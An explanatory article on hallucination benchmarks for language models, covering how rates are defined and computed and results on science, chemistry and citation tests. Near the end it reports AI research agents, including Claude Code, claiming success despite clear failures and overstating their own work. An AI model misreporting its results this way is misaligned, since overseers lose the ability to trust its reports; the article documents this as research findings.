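# Hallucination benchmarks for science, specialist fields and everyday questions, and what they show about the reliability of language models

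## What counts as a hallucination, and how is its rate calculated?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece and picks one. In AI research, a *hallucination* is a statement that a model presents as fact although it is false or unsupported by its sources, such as a wrong birth year or a court case that never took place. Researchers use *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, to measure how often models hallucinate.

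The probabilities come from patterns in the model's training text. The model does not look anything up unless the developer adds a search tool. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) describes models as absorbing statistical correlations rather than grounded facts. It gives the example of GPT-3, an older model that responded to incomplete clinical prompts with fluent, made-up prescriptions. Prescriptions have a very regular form (drug, dose, frequency, duration), so a model trained on many of them can easily reproduce it, but the pattern does not supply the right drug for a particular patient. Readers therefore cannot tell a false sentence from a true one by how smoothly it reads.

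### Factuality, faithfulness and other errors

Researchers sort hallucinations by what they conflict with. A *factuality error* conflicts with real-world facts. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a machine-written biography of the fighter Glover Teixeira, which said he became an American citizen on November 25, 2023. He became one in November 2020.

A *faithfulness error* conflicts with, or goes beyond, the document or conversation that the model received. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three AI tools on questions about supplied documents. In one answer, ChatGPT described a possible TikTok ban as American lawmakers' response to Chinese policy, but the document it cited did not contain this claim. Because faithfulness is judged against the document, a faithful summary will be false if the document is wrong, and adding a true fact from the model's training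 to a summary is still a faithfulness error.

Answers with citations can fail in two ways. A *reference failure* means that the cited source does not exist or that the answer misidentifies it. A *content failure* means that the source is real but does not support the claim attributed to it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a content failure in which a claim correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a widely used quiz for language models, but stated that the quiz covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the SimpleQA paper, the quiz's questions must have answers that do not change over time.

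Fan and colleagues also want to keep some mistakes out of the count altogether:

- **Reasoning slips.** Their example is 1 + 1 = 3, which shows faulty reasoning and not an invented fact.
- **Outdated knowledge.** A model names a prime minister who left office after its training data ended.
- **Failed retrieval.** The search tool brings back the wrong material. In Min and colleagues' test, a search error led the search engine PerplexityAI to write that little information exists about Zamfir Arbore, a man with his own Wikipedia page.

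Definitions of hallucination vary. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) counts a logical inconsistency within an answer as a type of faithfulness error. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark graded by people, defines a hallucination as an unsupported real-world fact and treats any other wrong output as a plain error, yet it also counts an answer that misreads the question as a faithfulness hallucination. The same bad answer can therefore raise a model's hallucination rate on one benchmark but not on another. The type of error matters to developers because newer training data will fix an outdated answer but not an invented one.

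Benchmark makers see only a model's output, so they cannot cleanly separate the causes of a wrong answer. Instead, they try to write questions in which some causes cannot arise. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), who introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, would not accept a question about who Meredith's partner is in the series *Grey's Anatomy*. The question had to ask about her partner in season 13, so that an old answer would still be correct.

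### The choices behind a test

Hallucination tests differ in what the model may consult. In a *closed-book* test it answers from what it learned in training, without search or documents. Other tests give it a search engine, or a document and an instruction to stay within the text. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a suite from Google, tests each of these separate abilities with its own set of questions. Its closed-book questions cover topics that interest many users, and every answer appears in Wikipedia, so a model has very likely met it in training. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists closed-book scores of 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55.8% for GPT-5. With a supplied document, GPT-5 led narrowly, 69.6% to 69.0%, so a reader who inferred the order on one test from the other would have been wrong.

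The wording of the instructions also affects the rate, because a model can *abstain*, meaning that it declines to answer or says that it does not know. On a cleaned-up version of the SimpleQA quiz, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% when given no added instructions, according to the *SimpleQA Verified* page from the research group Epoch AI. In August 2026, Epoch AI began to tell models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Across the models it retested, abstentions fell from an average of 15% of questions to under 1%. Other testers tell models to answer only if they are confident, so their scores do not measure the same thing as scores from prompts that encourage guessing.

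A model's hallucination rate may also depend on the length of the answers tested. SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A question was included only if two people independently reached the same answer and at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. Short answers are easy to grade as correct, incorrect or not attempted, but most of what chatbots write is longer. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that does well on short answers also does well on long ones. There is some reason to doubt it, because Min and colleagues found that facts late in a biography were wrong more often than facts near its start, which a test of one-line answers can't detect.

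All the tests so far are *generation benchmarks*, in which the model writes a text and someone checks it for hallucinations. In a *detection benchmark*, the tester supplies the text and the model or tool has to spot the hallucinations in it. A good score on a detection benchmark shows skill at checking, but it is weak evidence of how often the same model makes things up when it writes.

Checking answers by hand is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 for each biography, and Fan and colleagues' two annotators needed around ten hours for ten answers on research topics. Most benchmarks therefore use a *judge model*, a language model that grades whether an answer is correct or a claim is supported. Judge models make mistakes too, but short answers are simple to grade. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA answers by hand, they disagreed with the judge on two.

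### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single grade for the whole answer is not very informative. Even a sentence can be too large a unit to grade. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues examined, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. In their solution, now the standard method, a checker splits the answer into *atomic claims*, statements that can each be checked separately, looks for evidence on each, and decides whether the evidence supports it. For example, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry" contains four atomic claims, one each for the city, the year and the two prizes. If only the year were wrong, three of the four would still count as correct.

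To build FActScore, Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked each model for a biography of each person. A language model split the biographies into atomic claims, and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then compared each claim with the English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score is the share of supported claims, averaged over the biographies, excluding refusals. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, an older OpenAI model 42.5%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These figures are for models from early 2023 and are of historical interest only.

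*OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, restates the method's assumptions that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. The second is clearly a convenience, since a wrong middle name and a wrong cause of death count the same. A claim can also be unsupported without being false. The claim that Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* was marked unsupported because his own Wikipedia page does not mention it, although the newspaper's page does. The score also does not account for what an answer leaves out, so a model that writes three safe sentences can score higher than one that writes a full and mostly accurate page.

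SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, replaced Wikipedia with the open web and the annotators with a language model. It came out in 2024 with LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long, fact-filled answers. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a model extracts claims that make sense out of context. For each claim it writes a search query, reads the results from Google and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds it decides whether the results support the claim. SAFE uses only the snippets on the results page, so it may reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table or a footnote of a PDF, and an ambiguous snippet can make it accept a false one. This matters much more for technical facts than for those in an encyclopedia. Fan and colleagues' own checker therefore opens web pages and PDFs and searches their full text.

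### Three rates

Once each claim has a verdict, there are two obvious ways to add them up.

*Claim-level rate* = hallucinated claims ÷ all claims checked

*Response-level rate* = answers with at least one hallucination ÷ all answers

Suppose that a model writes ten answers of ten claims each, and that ten of the hundred claims are false. The claim-level rate is 10%. The response-level rate, which is the share of answers with at least one false claim, depends on where the false claims fall, so it cannot be calculated from the claim-level rate alone. It is 10% if all ten are in one answer, 100% if each answer contains one, and about 67% on average if they are distributed at random. The claim-level rate matters to someone looking up a single fact, while the response-level rate matters to someone who forwards whole answers to a client.

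The gap between the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers that contain an error widens further as answers get longer. If 1% of claims are wrong and errors occur at random, about one in ten answers of ten claims contains an error. For answers of 35 claims, the average length of the ChatGPT biographies in FActScore, the share is about three in ten.

OpenAI publishes both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one *major* error. A judge model with web access checks answers to prompts that represent real ChatGPT conversations. In OpenAI's chart for the GPT-5 generation of 2025, the older model o3 got 12.7% of claims wrong and made a major error in 22.0% of answers. For gpt-5-thinking, the two figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. Its answers held seven or eight claims each, so if errors were spread randomly, nearly 30% of answers would have contained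 at least one. Either the errors are concentrated in a few answers or most of them are minor, but the chart doesn't show which.

Short questions need a different measure, because the model can abstain. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a closed-book benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, use four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. From these grades comes the third rate:

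*Guessing rate* = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

It gives the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. Artificial Analysis calls this the "hallucination rate", and the name invites a misreading. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a rate of 81% in November 2025. It did not get 81% of the questions wrong. It answered 39% correctly, and 81% of the remaining 61% comes to about 49% of all questions. (The benchmark's headline score is a separate index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.)

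*FactNet* (2026), a multilingual knowledge base also used to test models for hallucinations, uses another denominator, the number of questions that the model did not refuse. The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. The table applies three denominators to the SimpleQA results that Wei and colleagues published for 2024 models.

| Model | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions attempted | Guessing rate |
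|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 61.4% | 98.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.1% | 55.5% | 50.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19.6% | 79.4% | 20.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, has the best result in the first and last columns and the worst in the middle one. It declined to answer three in four questions, so it made few false statements overall, but four in five of the answers it did give were wrong. All three percentages are correct, and any of them could be reported as the model's hallucination rate.

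### Why general tests gave way to specialist ones

A benchmark stops being useful when the best models all score near the top. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) quotes a definition of this *saturation* as the point where scores have hit a practical ceiling and the leading models are statistically indistinguishable. The test for it divides the gap between the best model and a lower-ranked one among the leaders by the gap's standard error. A small result means the ranking is mostly noise.

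Models with web search soon came close to the highest score possible on SimpleQA. In the original paper, Wei and colleagues reported a best score of 42.7% closed-book, meaning without search. They estimated that about 3% of their questions were faulty, for instance because reputable sources disagree, so a perfect model would score roughly 97%. Fan and colleagues report 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search. Search had solved the task of finding one short fact already published on a web page. Closed-book models had more room to improve. On SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned-up version, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's report on its later model Claude Mythos Preview, gives 70.2%.

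Even without search, the best models had error rates of about 1% on both parts of LongFact, according to a chart OpenAI published for GPT-5. The lowest rate on FActScore's biographies in the same chart was 3.7%. The rates probably differ because LongFact asks about topics that the web covers thoroughly, whereas Min and colleagues deliberately included obscure people in FActScore. ChatGPT's FActScore in 2023 fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. A *niche fact*, meaning a true fact that appears rarely in a model's training text, is much harder for the model to get right than a famous one.

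Specialist work involves many niche facts, such as the holding of a minor court case, a dose in a national guideline or the third result of a paper with twelve citations. Fan and colleagues therefore built their benchmark from legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming, and took half of the research papers from those with 5 to 30 citations. Jackson and colleagues chose 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering, and kept questions that only an expert would be likely to answer. Hard questions can become too easy over time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed such questions for the current version of AA-Omniscience, along with the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and cut the total from 6,000 to 3,000.

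## How often do models get science wrong when they explain it?

Earlier tests of long scientific answers mostly covered biomedicine. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) introduced a broader benchmark, SciFactCheck. It has 2,500 prompts, 500 in each of five fields: engineering, the life sciences, the physical sciences and mathematics, the social and behavioural sciences, and the arts and humanities.

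Each prompt names a concept, such as silver nanoparticles or the gig economy, and asks for a 200-word paragraph of factual scientific claims. A second prompt asks for references that support the paragraph. Most of the models answer without looking anything up, but two have built-in search. In four of the five fields, the concepts come from survey papers with more than 100 citations, which are assumed to contain settled knowledge. The arts and humanities concepts come from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so the results for that field are really about philosophy.

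### Three kinds of error

SciFactCheck has separate metrics for unverifiable claims, overclaiming and false attribution.

An *unverifiable claim* is one that no trustworthy source supports. One example from the paper is the claim that mindfulness meditation activates the parasympathetic nervous system in 73% of clinical cases. Two metrics are used to detect such claims by checking each atomic claim in a paragraph. OpenFActScore checks them against the survey paper or encyclopedia article behind the concept and penalises very short answers. VeriScore checks them against Google results and also rewards coverage. A paragraph gets full marks for coverage if it has at least 19 supported claims, the median number of claims per answer.

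*Overclaiming* means overstating how widely, how exclusively or how certainly something holds. An example is the claim that cognitive behavioural therapy, a real treatment for depression, eliminates all its symptoms. Abu Ahmad and colleagues knew of no metric for overclaiming, so they used two measures of certainty as stand-ins. The first is how assertive the wording of each sentence is, which a program rates from 1 to 6. The second is the model's internal confidence, calculated as the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each piece of text as it wrote. Both measures are indirect because neither compares a claim with the evidence.

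*False attribution* covers invented and misidentified sources. For this the team built its own metric, CiteVal. If a model gives *n* references and *v* of them exist, then:

*P* (precision) = *v* ÷ *n*

*R* (recall) = *v* ÷ 5, but never more than 1

*CiteVal* = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

Recall is measured against 5, the median number of references per prompt across all the models. If a model lists eight references and four exist, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.8, and its CiteVal score is 0.8 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.62. A model that lists only two references, both real, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.4, so it scores about 0.57. Without the recall term, a model could get a perfect score by naming one famous paper every time.

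CiteVal uses a program to check whether a reference exists. The program looks up the reference's title or DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) in Crossref, a registry of scholarly works, and accepts the reference if the titles are at least 90% similar. It ignores the authors, year and journal, and it does not check whether the publication supports the paragraph. CiteVal therefore misses all content failures, as well as reference failures in which a real title has the wrong authors.

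No model scored highest on every metric. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had the highest VeriScore, 0.73, but a CiteVal of only 0.26. Sonar, Perplexity's model with web search, had the highest CiteVal, 0.45, and the lowest OpenFActScore, 0.58. Across 15,000 answers from six models, most correlations between the metrics were close to zero, so the accuracy of a model's paragraphs is almost no guide to the quality of its references. Even VeriScore and OpenFActScore, which both check claims, had a correlation of only 0.22, and in a small pilot study both agreed at best modestly with human annotators.

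The ranking of the fields also depended on the metric. VeriScore was highest in the life sciences and lowest in the arts and humanities, whereas CiteVal was highest in the arts and humanities. Abu Ahmad and colleagues warn against ranking the fields by the claim-checking scores, because good evidence is easier to find in some fields than in others.

### Does training on scientific papers help?

Seven of the 18 models are science-tuned, meaning that their developers took a finished general model and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on scientific text. Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared each one with the general model it was built from. The table lists the general model's score first. Internal confidence scores closer to zero indicate higher confidence, and model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

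| General model → science-tuned model | OpenFActScore | CiteVal | Assertive wording (1–6) | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 | 4.77 → 4.82 | −0.166 → −0.228 |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 | 4.79 → 4.80 | −0.205 → −0.169 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 | 4.79 → 4.79 | −0.360 → −0.374 |
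| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM1.5 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 | 4.78 → 4.75 | −0.116 → −0.173 |
| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM1.5 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 | 4.81 → 4.79 | −0.114 → −0.105 |
| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 | 4.85 → 4.91 | −0.097 → −0.141 |
| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 | 4.83 → 4.85 | −0.149 → −0.108 |

As a group, the science-tuned models scored worse on all three factuality metrics, and they worded their claims more assertively despite being less confident internally. CiteVal scores fell in all seven pairs. OpenFActScore fell in five and barely changed in the two SciTulu pairs. VeriScore, which the team ran on only three pairs, fell from 0.594 to 0.549 for SciLitLLM1.5 7B, barely changed for SciTulu 70B, and rose from 0.604 to 0.629 for OpenScholar, probably because OpenScholar retrieves papers before it answers.

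Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model the confident style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. The individual model pairs support this idea less than the group averages do. Internal confidence fell in the four pairs with 7 or 8 billion parameters and rose in the three larger ones. Only two models, SciTulu 7B and S1-Base 8B, became more assertive while losing internal confidence, and the largest change in wording was about 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 6, too small for a reader to notice.

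CiteVal scores fall much more consistently, but a lower score does not always mean that a model invented more references. The SciTulu models scored low partly because they gave few references. SciTulu 7B gave an average of 0.2 per prompt and tended to copy the two examples in the instructions, which did not count. SciTulu 70B gave 2.1, compared with 5.1 for its general counterpart.

The bigger limit is the choice of models. Sixteen of the 18 are open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the two closed ones, GPT-4o-mini and Sonar, were not among the strongest available in 2026. The science-tuned models also differ in their training methods and data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause of their worse results. The result is a good reason not to trust a small model more because it was tuned for science, but it does not show how scientific training would affect a frontier model.

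### Invented chemistry

Chemistry is a convenient field for studying made-up claims, because a molecule has a definite structure to check them against. *How to Detect and Defeat Molecular Mirage* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces Mol-Hallu, a metric that scores answers to questions about molecules in the public database PubChem. The model receives each molecule as a SMILES string, a line of text that encodes its atoms and bonds.

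Older metrics count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, so a wrong chemical name in an otherwise matching sentence barely lowers the score. In one case, the reference answer named the plants *Sorbus cuspidata* and *Calceolaria dentata* as the source of a compound. The model instead named the plants as "pentahydroxy" and "benzoate", which are chemical terms. Three standard metrics scored this answer between 79% and 88%, while the Mol-Hallu metric scored it 43%.

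The metric works in three steps:

1. It finds the scientific terms in the answer with the help of a list of 97,219 entries. A term earns full credit if it appears in the reference answer. It can still earn credit if it appears only in PubChem's description of the molecule, and otherwise it earns nothing.
2. It combines the score for these terms with a score for the ordinary words. The weight of the scientific terms is the square root of the share that are wrong. If 1% are wrong, the weight is 10%, and if 25% are wrong, it is 50%. A few inventions therefore pull the score down quickly.
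3. It combines the result with recall, which measures how much of the reference answer the model reproduced.

A higher score is better, despite the metric's name. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 62.2 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 55.7. Answers contained three or four wrong terms on average. The molecule-trained MolT5 models had no advantage over general T5 models of similar size. They scored about the same at two sizes and much lower at the third, 44.7 against 60.2. This is consistent with the SciFactCheck results.

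Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did worse than related ordinary models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 46.7, and Alibaba's QwQ scored 25.6 against 50.0 for Qwen2.5. The researchers blame invented terms in the long working and weaker reliance on stored knowledge. But the reasoning models also scored much lower on older word-matching metrics, and Mol-Hallu rewards matching words too, so some of the gap may come from differences in phrasing.

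In a further experiment, performance fell by about 5% when the researchers hid the molecule's structure, and by about 21% when they hid or confused the drug's name in the question. The models were mostly recalling what they had learned about a named drug, and hardly used the structure. This is a serious weakness for drug discovery, where a new molecule has no name that a model could have read about.

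Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, checked claims about functional groups in the reasoning texts of four families of open reasoning models. Functional groups are small clusters of atoms, such as a carboxylic acid, that give a molecule its typical behaviour, and software can test claims about them directly against the molecule's structure. When the task was to turn a description into a molecule, the chemistry model Chem-R invented at least one functional group in 35% of its reasoning texts. The rate was still about 31% when its answer was exactly correct.

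The researchers then replaced true functional groups in the working with false ones. This turned only 1% to 11% of correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model, so the answers mostly did not depend on those claims. A chemist who checks an answer by reading the working may therefore be checking claims that had little effect on it.

This experiment also complicates the case against scientific fine-tuning, because specialist training can evidently reduce hallucinations, at least in a field where a program can check the claims during training. In the general model behind Chem-R, 34.7% of the structural claims were invented. Fine-tuning on chemistry cut the rate to 22.1%, and further training with rewards based only on whether the answer was correct left it at 22.6%. The researchers then rewarded correct answers only if the working contained no invented groups, and the rate fell to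 4.3% with no loss of performance.

### Questions without a known answer

A model can also go wrong by explaining something nobody knows. Bajpai, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?* with SCiPS-QA, a set of 742 hard yes/no questions. Of these, 510 had an established answer. The other 232 were open problems, mostly from Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems, and the model had to recognise that science had no answer to them yet.

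GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, was right on 75% of the settled questions but recognised only 43% of the open ones. Llama 3 70B was right on 74% of the settled questions and recognised 58% of the open ones. The version trained to follow instructions was right on 78% of the settled questions but recognised only 29% of the open ones. A model can score well on open questions by answering "don't know" too often, so a high score on them is not impressive on its own. Llama 2 7B Chat recognised 40% of the open questions but was right on only 28% of the settled ones.

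Bajpai and colleagues also asked people with degrees in the subjects to rate from 1 to 5 how convincing GPT-4 Turbo's explanations were. Correct explanations scored higher overall, but a considerable share of the incorrect ones scored above 3. Graders who saw the model's final answer as well as its reasoning were better at spotting bad explanations.

These results are old, and the answer key may be out of date too. Of the 232 open problems in SCiPS-QA, 165 are in mathematics and theoretical computer science. AI systems have since helped to resolve long-standing conjectures, as Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. If one of those conjectures is in the dataset, a model that gives the correct answer today would be marked wrong. Anyone who reruns the test should first check which problems are still open.

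Open problems also call for guesses, and some researchers do not want to count every unsupported idea as a fault. In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave six models 100 open-ended tasks in ten scientific fields. They sorted the outputs into "defective" hallucinations, which contradict facts or scientific principles, and "intelligent" ones, which score at least 4 out of 5 for originality and value and at least 3 for feasibility. The distinction is useful for brainstorming, but "hallucination" seems the wrong word for the second group, because a model that offers an idea as speculation has not presented it as fact.

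### What the newest models get right

Models from late 2025 onwards know established science well. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of experiments, also tests the background knowledge its questions require. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 95.0% of the background questions correctly, GPT-5.2 94.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.9%. The older open model Llama 3.3 70B answered 83.9% correctly.

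The much lower scores published for advanced physics are misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 47.3% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote to be very hard. Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine apparent errors on six physics benchmarks. Most came from wrong reference answers, unclear questions or faulty grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18. On the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises, the physicists attributed only 4 of the 152 cases they examined to mistakes by the model.

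GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam after physicists removed the flawed questions. That score is probably somewhat too high, because the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, so the ones they removed were ones it tended to fail. CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, gives better evidence. The physicists repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped one, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

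These physics tests grade only the final answer, which a model can get right even when its explanation is poor. *ChemExplain* (2026) comes closer to testing explanations, with multiple-choice questions about why chemical results turn out as they do. Eight chemists averaged 73.3% on 600 of the questions without seeing the source papers. Of 140 errors by GPT-5.4, 125 were on questions that at least five of the eight chemists got right.

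In materials science, some models hallucinate much more than others. *SCALAR* (2026) scores models on structural hallucination, where lower is better. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.135 on familiar cases and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.652. In *MatSciBench* (2025), however, models without extended reasoning got more answers wrong because of gaps in knowledge, miscalculation and misread questions than because of invented content.

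An invented statement can also make a model's later reasoning less accurate. *PHRBench* (2026) added hallucinated text to the prompts of 18 models. Accuracy fell by 8.3 percentage points in biomedicine, 7.1 in physics and 6.6 in chemistry. Chemistry had the smallest drop in points, but because the models answered only 23% of its questions correctly to begin with, they lost more than a quarter of their correct answers there, compared with about a seventh in biomedicine.

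A model that knows textbook science may not know individual papers. Without web search, GPT-5.2-thinking had a hallucination rate of 75% on research questions from Fan and colleagues.

### Overclaiming in research reports

SciFactCheck could measure overclaiming only indirectly. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations, and compared the reports' claims with the evidence itself. The paper uses the term *smoothing* for the error of turning mixed or limited evidence into a stronger conclusion than the sources allow.

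Their method, SmoothScore, first picks out the main conclusions of a report. For each one, a language model searches the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searches for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion. The evidence is grouped by topic, and a judge model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more counts as a material overstatement.

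One report, for instance, concluded that a newer method of generating images looked more promising than systems built around Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. A paper it cited reported that human judges preferred the newer method, but a table in the same paper showed that method scoring lower than a Stable Diffusion model on a standard test.

On the largest of the four sets of tasks, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions contained a material overstatement, compared with 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The percentages depend on how strict the judge model is, but the gaps between systems are too wide to dismiss. Scores of 5 were rare, at most 1.8% for any of these five systems on any set. Nearly all the conclusions had a real source and some support, so a checker that tests only whether a cited document supports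 the claim would pass many of the overstated ones.

The wording of papers may be part of the cause. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly articles state their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, so a system that reads only abstracts would pick up the stronger version. Singha Roy and colleagues found that Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and that engaging with the full documents can reduce smoothing. But Luna was one of the two most careful systems, so skipping the full text can't be the whole explanation.

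Models may also treat broad claims as more believable than people do. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models rate *generics*, which are statements such as "exercise improves memory" that don't specify for whom or under what conditions. The models rated these statements higher than either group of people did.

Models can also overstate the success of their own work. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes AI agents that attempted research on their own and reported success despite clear failures. In one case, Claude Code called its output "the first ever paper" in a field. The researchers suspect that the cause is the stage of training that rewards a model for being agreeable and helpful, though they did not test this. They also traced part of the problem to the agents judging their results from summary files written during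 the experiments, without going back to the raw logs.

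## Can models and automatic checkers recognise a false scientific statement?

A researcher who doubts a paragraph from a chatbot may ask a second model to check it. Benchmark makers do the same when they use a judge model. These checks are useful only if the second model can tell false scientific statements from true ones. Detection benchmarks measure this ability.

*Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes SciHal, a competition to label claims from answers by Scopus AI, the publisher Elsevier's research assistant. *SciHallu* (Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori, 2025) uses altered paragraphs from research papers, and *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026) uses altered answers from Reddit's science forum r/AskScience. The SHROOM-CAP competition used answers containing models' own mistakes. *Confabulations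 from ACL Publications (CAP)* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) presents the data, and *SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) gives the competition's results.

| Benchmark | Text to check | Origin of the errors | Labels | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciHal | 4,592 claims from answers to 488 questions | A model altered 65% of the claims | Three broad or eight detailed | F1 0.62 (broad), 0.47 (detailed) |
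| SciHallu | 62,596 paragraphs based on papers from 2018–2021 | GPT-4o-mini inserted them | Hallucinated or not, or four levels | Accuracy 82% (two labels), 43% (four) |
| ReFACT | 1,001 Reddit answers | Gemma 2 27B inserted them | Correct or not, plus the place of the error | Accuracy 71% on single answers |
| SHROOM-CAP | Over 7,000 answers to 900 questions about papers | 16 open models made them unprompted | Factual mistake or not, language mistake or not | F1 from 0.92 (English) to 0.64 (Gujarati) for factual mistakes |

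F1 combines precision and recall using the same formula as in CiteVal. Here, precision is how often a checker is right when it applies a label, and recall is how often it applies the label when it should. A perfect score is 1. Random guessing about factual mistakes in SHROOM-CAP scored between 0.37 and 0.54, depending on the language.

The low SciHal score came from an unusually hard test. Each claim came with up to 20 abstracts, and the checker had to label it as supported, contradicted or unverifiable based on them. An expert and a language model first labelled every claim separately. The test set contains only claims on which the two disagreed, with final labels from further experts. On such disputed claims, a second expert agreed with the first only 55% of the time. If one expert's labels were scored against the other's, the F1 would be about 0.54, so the winning system agreed with the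 final labels roughly as well as the two experts agreed with each other.

The winners combined small models that they had fine-tuned to judge whether one text follows from another. A team that prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 0.56. The fine-tuned systems may have had an advantage, because every question in the test set also appeared in the training set, though with different claims.

### Which errors are easy to spot?

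A wrong number is fairly easy to recognise when the source is available. One example in SciHal's annotation guidelines is a claim that gives a concentration as 90% when the source gives 80%. On the disputed claims, one expert used the label for numeric errors 27 times and the other used it 45 times, and they agreed on it for 18 claims.

Missing information is much harder to label consistently. In the guidelines' example, the source states that regular exercise, combined with a balanced diet and a healthy lifestyle, can reduce the risk of heart disease by 30% and also improve mental health, but the claim is only that exercise "mainly enhances mental well-being". One expert used this label 105 times and the other 79 times, but they chose it for the same claim only four times. They also agreed poorly on misinterpretation, the label that covers overclaiming. Even experts therefore have trouble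 consistently labelling the kind of overstatement that Singha Roy and colleagues found in research reports.

ReFACT compares two kinds of error, reversed statements and swapped terms. One Reddit answer explained that when cells replicate, there is a very small chance that "your DNA" gets copied incorrectly. One altered version says there is *no* chance, and another replaces "your DNA" with "your RNA". Across the benchmark, GPT-4o located 66% of the reversed statements but only 47% of the swapped terms, although it had been told in the prompt that the answer contained an error. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 69% and 13%.

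Part of this gap may come from the scoring. The model has to pick out a whole sentence when a statement is reversed, but when a term is swapped it has to pick out the specific words, with at least 50% overlap. Even so, most wrong guesses were not near misses. Wang and colleagues examined 5,826 wrong guesses by seven open models and found that 91% had no overlap with the error. Many pointed to another technical term or name in the answer.

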